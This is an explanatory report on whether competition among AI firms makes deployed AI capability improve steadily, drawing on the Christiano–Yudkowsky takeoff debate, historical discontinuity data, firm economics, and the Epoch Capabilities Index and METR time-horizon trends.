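# Commercial incentives and the pace of improvement in deployed AI capability

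## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to get better?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text, computer code and other output. A small number of firms turn these models into chat assistants like ChatGPT, coding tools, and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The firms compete for the same customers and release new versions many times a year. One view is that this competition makes the products improve at a steady pace. Whether that is right matters because buyers and governments can plan for steady improvement far more easily than for sudden jumps.

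As of December 2026, the most capable models on general sale are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, offer the strongest models that anyone can download, which trail those three by some months.

### Laboratory, product and use

People who say that AI is getting better may mean any of three things. Laboratory capability is what a firm's best model can do, whether or not anyone outside the firm can buy it. Deployed capability is what the systems available to customers can do. Usage is the extent to which people and firms use that deployed capability.

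The gap between a company's internal models and its products can be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far more capable than anything the two companies have released. These are insiders' descriptions rather than test scores, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. Whether a model counts as deployed can also depend on the customer. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.1 but different safeguards, and only customers in trusted programs for cybersecurity and life sciences can get it, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

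Usage, in turn, lags behind the product. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares people on the same ChatGPT Plus plan by how many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, the model used for reasoning before it replied. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these reasoning tokens as the median user. Among active users at paying businesses, 14% had never used reasoning. The gap between companies is growing. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the top tenth of business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical customers in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January, although both groups had access to the same models.

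Any ranking by tokens will show a gap between the top tenth and the middle, so the tripling is the informative part. Token counts also don't measure value, since a long answer may be worth less than a short one. OpenAI sells tokens, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* pointed out that heavier use would primarily benefit OpenAI itself. Still, the same product clearly does very different amounts of work for different users.

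The three quantities can therefore move separately. If a firm stopped releasing models, its laboratory capability could keep rising while its customers saw no improvement. A company that trains its staff to use a model raises usage without changing the model.

### How a product gets better

A firm has several ways to improve what it sells, and the cheapest can cost less than a thousandth of the dearest.

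Pretraining is the expensive way to improve a system. In this first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and a bigger run generally produces a more capable model to build everything else on. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel cites leaked OpenAI documents that suggest training costs of roughly $10 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending, puts Anthropic's 2025 training bill at $4.1 billion, nearly as much as the $4.5 billion the company took in that year.

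Those totals cover all training, and much of the money is spent finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about a tenth paid for the final runs behind released models. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs took about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The sample is small and each estimate is very uncertain, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies, despite their very different sizes.

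Post-training is the training that turns a pretrained model into a useful product. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team arrives with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year on aerodynamics and adjustments. The best teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. The writer's team raised the average test score of OLMoE, an open research model, from 35 to 48 by improving the post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

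Post-training also produces reasoning models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, trains it to work through a problem at length before it answers. According to Epoch AI, the early gains were so large that AI firms prioritized this technique over pretraining when allocating their limited training computing, and GPT-5 used less training computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI did not expect this advantage to last, because at the growth rates of the time, tripling the computing for post-training would soon have required nearly tripling the whole training computing budget.

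Other improvements change the model little or not at all. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The newsletter One Useful Thing calls scaffolds "harnesses" and says good ones further improve what the model can already do. Building a scaffold requires more engineering than computing power. Scaffolding is one form of elicitation, which means getting better performance from an existing model. Other forms are prompting, further training and using more computing power when the model runs.

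How much can elicitation buy? Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five families of technique: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and generating training data. To compare them, they asked how much extra training computing would have produced the same gain. Some techniques matched 5 to 20 times more training computing at under 1% of the cost. In Epoch AI's summary of the study, the one-time cost was always below 10% of pretraining and often below 0.1%. The models were those of 2023, and firms have since built many of these techniques into their products, so the same tricks would probably buy less today. Gains of this kind that nobody has yet collected are an overhang: capability that existing models or resources could deliver at modest cost but do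 not yet deliver. (OpenAI's "capability overhang" is a different gap, the one between products and their users.)

A firm can also use more computing on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or having it produce many answers and keeping the best. The firm pays for this extra computing on every request. Most of the techniques in the 2023 review left running costs unchanged, but a few raised them as much as a hundredfold.

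A deployed AI system also gets better when its price falls, because a customer with a fixed budget can get more done, even if the system can do nothing new. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Prices have fallen much further over longer periods. In late 2021 OpenAI charged $60 to process a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, with its GPT-3 model. Three years later, models of equal ability did it for six cents, according to the business school IMD. The most capable model of the day stayed expensive throughout. Price cuts can also lower the seller's revenue. Anthropic estimated that its own did so by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra.

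### How AI firms earn money

Anthropic earns most of its income by charging customers per token. Its finances became public when it prepared to list its shares in October 2026, and usage fees made up about 80% of its $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of that year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). By Sacra's figures, Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens the customer sends and $20 per million the model produces. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus, and Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much. An agent that reads files, runs tests and checks its own work calls the model many times, so a customer's bill can grow without a single new user.

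Most of the remainder comes from subscriptions. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and plans with larger allowances cost $100 or $200. OpenAI has also begun testing ads on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, a low-priced plan.

Large organisations sign enterprise contracts, which commonly combine a fee per employee with charges for usage. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted 11,900 customers each worth more than $100,000 a year to Anthropic, up from 950 in September 2025. Many of the contracts let the customer cut back or leave at short notice, so Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to firms that commit to a minimum spend over several years.

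How customers pay affects which improvements are profitable for a firm. If they pay per token, a model that can do more work brings in more money as soon as customers give it that work. If they pay a flat subscription fee, heavier use of a better model raises the firm's costs without raising the fee. The firm then gains from the improvement only if it attracts subscribers, keeps them from leaving or moves them to a more expensive plan.

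Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what a model does. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, alter it or sell access to it. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the American hosting company Fireworks sells access to it. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model. A developer that publishes weights can still charge for its own service, but it competes with hosts that didn't pay to train the model.

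Unlike ordinary software, AI models are expensive to run for customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI earned about $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent about $4 billion of it on computing to run its models. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing of all kinds. Its ratio of revenue to computing cost fell from 2.08 that quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because it had bought expensive short-term capacity.

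### The claim, and one improvement's route to a user

The claim under test is that firms competing on usefulness ship each worthwhile improvement soon after it becomes possible, so deployed capability rises steadily. An improvement is worthwhile if customers gain more from it than it costs to provide. A firm that holds one back risks losing customers to a rival that ships it, so few worthwhile improvements should accumulate unused. Executives describe their aims in similar terms. *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, an essay by the OpenAI executive Simo, predicted that the leader in AI would be whichever company turns frontier research into undeniably useful products. Testing whether capability rises steadily requires choosing a scale. If models finish one-hour tasks this year, two-hour tasks next year and four-hour tasks the year after, their progress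 is steady when measured in doublings but accelerates when measured in hours.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher notices that models make mistakes when they add up long company accounts, and guesses that post-training could teach a model to calculate each total a second way before answering. If nobody has this idea, or the only person who has it cannot interest a manager, the process stalls and customers never get the fix, however cheap it would have been.

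She needs computing power to test the guess, and research competes with paying customers for it. OpenAI, for example, divides its computing power between developing models and serving around a billion people, according to Epoch AI. Her experiment may have to wait behind others that look more promising, or lose its place when customer demand jumps.

Suppose the firm tries the method and accounting errors fall by a third. If its standard tests contain programming puzzles and school mathematics but no ledgers, the scores will barely move, and the team may choose some other change for the next model. The method could also raise running costs. If it makes answers 30% longer, the output cost of a 10,000-token answer rises from 20 cents to 26 at Opus 5.5's price. Customers who pay per token may object, and the firm absorbs the extra cost for subscribers, so a manager could reasonably leave the method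 out or ship it as an option that few people find.

If the change goes into a new model, the wait for a release may not be long. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted one new frontier model (one of the most capable at the time of its release) every 38 days in 2023 and every 8 days so far in 2026. Those figures combine all the major laboratories, so the customers of any one firm wait longer. A new model also contains many changes at once. If it turns out to be alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems, the firm may hold it back, and customers would not get the accounting fix or any of the other improvements in it.

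When a firm fixes some of its model's errors, a bookkeeper who uses the model can see the errors it still makes but can't easily see the ones it has stopped making. Unless she runs the old and new versions side by side, she has little reason to pay more or to switch from a competitor, so the firm earns little from the fix. Competitors may also copy the method. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, advances spread between AI companies through products, hires and conversation. This helps every firm's customers but reduces what the originator gains.

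The bookkeeper's employer has to connect the model to its ledgers and decide who may show it confidential records and which of its totals a person still checks. Until then, her office may keep using the model to draft emails even though it can do the accounts.

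## Why would competition for customers make AI improve steadily?

The claim that competition makes deployed capability rise steadily rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Customers pay more for AI systems that are more useful to them, so firms earn money by raising usefulness.
2. Many well-funded firms know this and search for ways to do it.
3. They take the large, cheap gains first, as soon as existing methods and hardware allow.
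4. The gains that remain at any moment are small or expensive, so deployed capability rises through many small steps.

The fourth step doesn't quite follow from the other three. If the next discovery is enormous, competition will only lead companies to it sooner. The argument therefore also assumes that big improvements nearly always have weaker, partial versions that somebody can build and sell first. Most of the dispute is about that assumption.

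### Christiano's argument

The argument comes from a debate about "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) thought a continuous acceleration across the economy was more likely than the scenario some people expected, in which a small group makes a breakthrough and leaves the rest of the world behind. He reasoned that before anyone builds a very capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable.

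Christiano argued that AI developers will optimize for usefulness directly, "and so progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear". He was responding to an apparent counterexample from human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but almost none of the technology, so a modest biological change seems to have produced a huge leap. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or toolmaking. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, but others can change abruptly.

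The Astral Codex Ten article *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. That can only happen at a company that has spent years not caring about profit. In this report's terms, the chimpanzee had an overhang, and firms that want revenue should not leave one that large unused.

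Christiano also proposed a test, predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Neither doubling has happened yet, so the test remains open. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A pass would not show that AI improves in equal steps, because growth could climb from 3% to 19% to 100% a year and still satisfy the prediction. Output also depends on how much deployed AI is used, as well as on how capable it is.

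If competition prevents large jumps, then large jumps should occur where there was little competition. Christiano made this explicit in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a long written exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had argued since 2008 that AI could shoot past human ability in anything from hours to a few years. Christiano said that things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them.

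The test case was the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, years before many people expected it. In a second exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that this happened because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go until DeepMind put a large team on it. He also tried to measure the jump on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo's successor stood about 3,200 points above a leading program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in five. Some of the gain came from more hardware, and testing a program against versions of itself tends to inflate its rating. Christiano finally estimated that DeepMind had arrived about ten years ahead of the trend, twice his estimate earlier in the conversation.

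The jump was real, and larger than he had first allowed. Low investment is a plausible reason for it, but one game can't establish a general rule. If the rule holds, such jumps should become rarer as investment grows. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending perhaps $1 billion a year on the relevant AI technologies. By 2024 OpenAI alone was spending about five times that on research computing.

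### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's main objection was that most of an invention's parts may produce almost none of its effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Nobody built a company on 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas that is now worth a tenth of Amazon. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were gliders, not slightly slower powered aeroplanes.

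Yudkowsky drew a more general version from nuclear physics. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, one split leads to about a thousand in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction keeps growing. An engineer who gradually raises that average sees almost nothing happen until it passes 1, and then a great deal. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold, whereas Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come well before AI that is great at it.

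Yudkowsky still defended the chimpanzee comparison. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the result shows that a small change to a brain can open up a huge range of abilities at once. If so, AI developers may come across such a change too. The point about selection explains why evolution could go so long without making this gain, but it does not show that developers will make it gradually. Astral Codex Ten sided with Christiano and concluded that the comparison deserves little weight. How much it deserves depends on how closely today's training methods resemble a search that has already tried the obvious changes.

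Another reply disputed the assumption that firms look ahead. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter, yet in Yudkowsky's view they reacted slowly to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande. If traders with money at stake miss what an attentive newspaper reader can see, AI firms may miss things too. These examples are weak evidence, since Yudkowsky conceded that a 2% market move is close to noise. But even a real delay of some weeks in a market would be very different from an industry ignoring a large improvement for years.

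Christiano and colleagues eventually described the disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry". Yudkowsky had single inventions in mind. Christiano thought inventions usually start out too weak to matter much and become more like industries as people invest in improving them. The Wright Flyer, for example, had to get much better before it was important. He noted that even the atomic bomb, which he treated as the extreme case, took years and tens of billions of dollars, and would have needed more time and money before it clearly beat conventional weapons on destruction per dollar.

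Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about which measure of AI progress to use. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of improvement is the same. Yudkowsky objected that people can find a smooth measure underneath almost any upheaval, but that it doesn't tell them when the upheaval will come. Christiano answered that he would also predict gradual change in the things people care about, including how much customers pay for AI and which jobs it does. Those are the right measures for an argument about customers, and they make his claim much easier to prove wrong.

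### How often did earlier technologies jump?

Bitcoin and the atomic bomb show that jumps happen, but not how often. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count them in 38 historical trends, from building heights to the temperature at which materials become superconductors.

AI Impacts extended each trend forward and calculated how many years early a new record had arrived. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts counted a record more than 10 years early as a substantial discontinuity, and one 100 or more years early as a large one. It called a discontinuity robust if, in its judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand well outside it.

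*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends studied. Many of these rest on sparse or noisy data. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, and 12 of the trends contained at least one. On average, such jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to jump, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to an average for technology in general. Even so, Grace wrote that large jumps had turned out to be more common than she had thought.

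The kind of measure mattered a lot. AI Impacts distinguished features, which are good to have but not the main purpose of the activity, from performance, which is close to that purpose.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of over 10 years | Of which 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

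Christiano's argument predicts that the performance buyers care about will improve steadily because people work on it constantly, while a single feature can be neglected until somebody has a reason to push it, and then jump. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile, but it carried a small payload and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much explosive power a dollar could buy.

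Six performance trends are weak evidence for a general rule. Grace listed as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into improving them. Chess fits that pattern, since programmers had competed at it for decades and the best program's rating showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. But Christiano pointed out that the ratings end at about the time the first neural-network methods arrived, so they may miss part of the effect.

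The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, supports Yudkowsky. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther by increments since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until a plane had the range to reach the other side. That flight raised the record speed about fourfold. No single improvement to the aeroplane had to be large, because a plane that could fly only 90% of the way was useless to people who wanted to cross. An AI agent that fails near the end of every long task would be in the same position.

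### Startups and the edge of a field

Small newcomers sometimes beat large software companies that have more money, staff and customers, and a whole industry of investors profits when they do. This is a problem for the theory that a crowded search removes the big gains. A defender can say that the winner was working on a problem nobody else had taken up, so the field was not crowded. But anyone can make that defence after the event, because whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Similarly, AI today is extremely crowded, but a particular technique within it may have three people working on it.

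Participants in the debate had some good answers to the objection that successful startups show investors overlook easy gains. Most startups fail, and a fair test would average the failures in with the successes. If the average return is roughly what investors get elsewhere for similar risk, there were no easy gains to overlook. Even the most successful startups are also small compared with the world economy. Christiano added that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster. In an important area, people notice and invest before it overtakes the old one, so an observer can see the gap closing well in advance. This helps with forecasts for the next year or two, but less with forecasts for ten years, because nobody can track the progress of a technique that hasn't been thought of yet.

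A harder objection is that steady progress may be the reason a field is crowded, rather than the result of crowding. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements has work for many ordinary engineers, whereas a field that offers a few huge ones has work for only a few people. If so, the thousands of engineers working on AI are evidence about the improvements available today, but little evidence about what comes after them. Both explanations predict that crowded fields improve smoothly, so the historical record can't easily distinguish between them.

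*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* goes further and argues that direct optimisation makes sudden change more likely. If the possibilities form a landscape where sudden changes are cliffs, a search that always takes the steepest route will go over more cliffs than one that wanders. That seems right for a new landscape, but it also implies that people who have searched a landscape for years found most of its accessible cliffs early, which is Christiano's point. New hardware or a new training method can still reveal unsearched ground.

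In 2021, critics also questioned whether the AI industry was efficient. They thought existing ideas might yield extremely powerful AI with less than ten million times the training compute then in use. If so, companies were within reach of the most valuable product in history and were spending little to get it. Anyone who believed competition was efficient had to conclude that powerful AI was further away, but the critics concluded that the industry had missed the opportunity. Spending has since risen steeply, so if firms did make this mistake, they corrected much of it within a few years. That is quick by the standards of most industries, but a few years of missed improvement would still be a large gap in a steady trend.

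### From small steps to equal steps

So far the argument supports gradual improvement, which is a weaker claim than steady improvement. Something that doubles every year grows without sudden jumps, but it gains more each year than the year before. Christiano expected growth to accelerate, and by "linear" he seems to have meant only that usefulness would rise without sudden leaps. The argument supports equal yearly gains only if multiplying resources by a given factor always produces the same gain and firms keep multiplying their resources at the same rate.

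Let *C* be capability on some scale and *R* the resources that go into producing it. Suppose that

*C* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *R*

where *a* and *b* are constants, and *b* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in resources buys. If resources begin at *R₀* and grow by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years *R* = *R₀gᵗ*, and

*C* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *R₀* + (*b* log₁₀ *g*) *t*

Time appears only in the last term, where a constant multiplies it. Capability therefore rises by *b* log₁₀ *g* every year.

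Suppose $1 billion buys a score of 50 and each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points. The table compares a firm that triples its spending each year with one that adds $2 billion each year.

| Year | Tripling: spending | Tripling: score | Adding $2bn: spending | Adding $2bn: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | 50.0 | $1bn | 50.0 |
| 1 | $3bn | 54.8 | $3bn | 54.8 |
| 2 | $9bn | 59.5 | $5bn | 57.0 |
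| 3 | $27bn | 64.3 | $7bn | 58.5 |
| 4 | $81bn | 69.1 | $9bn | 59.5 |

The firm that triples its spending every year gains about 4.8 points each year, but the spending increase needed for that gain grows from $2 billion in the first year to $54 billion in the last. If each gain also triples revenue from customers, the process can pay for itself. If each gain only doubles revenue, the ratio of spending to revenue rises by half each year, and the firm can continue only as long as investors are willing to cover the difference. Competition pushes firms to spend what they can raise, but it can't guarantee that they will be able to raise three times as much next year.

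In the formula, better methods count as extra resources, since a method that halves the computing needed for a result is worth as much as a doubled budget. Twelve small improvements of the kind in the original argument, each making resources go 10% further, multiply effective resources by about 3.1 over a year, slightly more than tripling the budget would. A firm that misses one of the twelve loses less than half a point. A single method worth a tenfold increase in resources would add 10 points at once, about two years of ordinary progress.

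The line bends if any of the factors behind it changes. If spending grows by 50% a year instead of tripling, the yearly gain falls from 4.8 points to 1.8. If spending stops growing, only better methods add anything. If returns fall so that a tenfold increase buys 5 points instead of 10, the firm has to multiply its spending by nine each year to keep up the old pace. A new method can raise capability once without changing the slope, or it can change the slope permanently. Changes of slope were common in the historical data. Grace counted fairly sharp ones in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one coincided with a discontinuity. Record superconducting temperatures rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

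A long straight trend can also be made up of many S-shaped curves, which is how the writer known as Gwern, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, described progress. Each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if another method is ready to take over. Past success in finding new methods is some reason to expect more of them, but the trend itself does not cause anyone to find them.

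### Diminishing returns in reasoning models

OpenAI's launch charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show roughly logarithmic returns. They plot scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school pupils, against computing power, on a scale where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The score rose from about 20% to 80% when the model used 100 times more computing to answer, and from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI used 100 times more for reinforcement learning. The pattern continued with o1's successor, o3, which went from about 26% to 88% on another version of the test as computing for reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore added roughly 30 points when used for answering and 16 when used for reinforcement learning. No score can pass 100%, so these lines must eventually flatten.

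Scaling up reinforcement learning still added little to the cost of training at first, because it started from almost nothing. If it uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by about 9%. By July 2025, a chart from xAI, the developer of Grok 4, put that model's reinforcement learning at about the same computing as its pretraining. Another tenfold increase from that level multiplies the total bill by 5.5 for the same 16 points or so, so the firm gets far less improvement for its total training spending than it did before.

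Each main GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Matching the gain from one such step by using more compute when the model runs takes very roughly 1,000 times more. Matching it through reinforcement learning takes about twice as many tenfold increases, or roughly a million times more compute. No firm can pay for an increase that large once reinforcement learning is a large share of its computing bill. These figures are rough extrapolations from 2024 and 2025 models, and they assume the method stays the same. A more efficient way to do reinforcement learning would change them, and firms facing that bill have a strong reason to look for one.

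Extra computing at use has a different drawback, which is that it adds to the cost of every request. If a model reasons for 30 times as long, each answer costs about 30 times as much to produce. At a fixed price per answer, longer reasoning brings steady improvement only if computing keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every year, the same spending would raise the score on the o1 chart by about nine points a year until it approached the top of the scale.

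## Has measured progress followed a straight line?

A score on a single test can't show a long trend. It stays near zero until models can answer some of the questions, and it stops rising near 100% however much the models improve. Researchers who follow the frontier therefore rely mainly on two measures with no fixed ceiling, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The best models' ECI scores have risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, more than twice as steeply as the line before it. Growth in the time horizon looks exponential and has also become faster.

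### How the ECI works

Epoch AI builds the ECI from scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Few benchmarks suit both a model of 2023 and a model of 2026, because the old model gets almost nothing right on the hard ones and the new model gets almost everything right on the easy ones. To put all the models on one scale, the index assumes that every score follows the same formula:

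score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

The score is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right, from 0 to 1. *C* is the model's capability, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The benchmark's slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-5, which has a capability of 150, has an expected score of σ(0.1 × 5) = σ(0.5), or 62%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, should score 18%, a model at 160 should score 82%, and one at 170 should score 92%. Moving from 150 to 160 adds 20 percentage points to the expected score, but moving from 160 to 170 adds only about 11, so the index can keep rising while scores on a benchmark level off near 100%.

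Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all of them. Even if two models took different tests, they can be compared through other models that took both. The capability scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, so the numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

### How the time horizon works

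The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs rather than how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on each task and averages the times of the successful attempts. Each AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve relating the model's success to the logarithm of human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

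GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That 50% is an average over very different kinds of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If *h* is the horizon, *t* is time and *T* is a constant, a straight line on the logarithm of the horizon has the form

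log₂ *h* = log₂ *h₀* + *t*/*T*

Whenever *t* increases by *T*, the right-hand side increases by 1, which doubles the task length because the logarithm is base 2. A straight line on this chart is therefore exponential growth in task length, with a doubling time of *T*. A model family that starts at one hour and doubles every four months reaches eight hours after a year and 64 hours after two. It gains 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second, but the line rises by the same amount in both years because each contains three doublings.

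The slope of the trend line is more reliable than any single point on it. METR (2026) put the usual error in a single estimate at about a factor of two in each direction. The human times are uncertain too, since some tasks have only a few successful attempts and others have only an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, for instance, the times for those tasks would be too short and the measured growth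 too slow.

The measured pace of progress depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 models. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the recent trend became steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
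|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row reuses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The later periods fall within the earlier ones and contain fewer models, so the 89-day figure is the least certain. But the doubling time gets shorter down both columns, which would not happen if one straight line described the whole period.

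### The break in 2024

The most careful test of whether progress sped up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Score *y* after *t* years | Meaning |
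|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the others |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | The pace may change once |
| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The yearly gain grows by a fixed amount |
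| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t₀*)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*eᶜᵗ | The yearly gain grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t₀* − *t*) | The score becomes infinite at date *t₀* |

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a stiff one, so a close fit proves little. The researchers therefore tested the curves on later data that they had left out of the fit. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, used it to predict the scores of later models, then added one model to the fitted set and repeated. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. They also removed single models, or blocks of data, to see whether the best-performing curve changed.

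Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. The comparison also unfairly favors the separate lines, because a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known that reasoning models would need their own.

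A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not targeted in their recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suggested this as a possible explanation, but also noted that the series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in pace. The three measures on which progress did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check.

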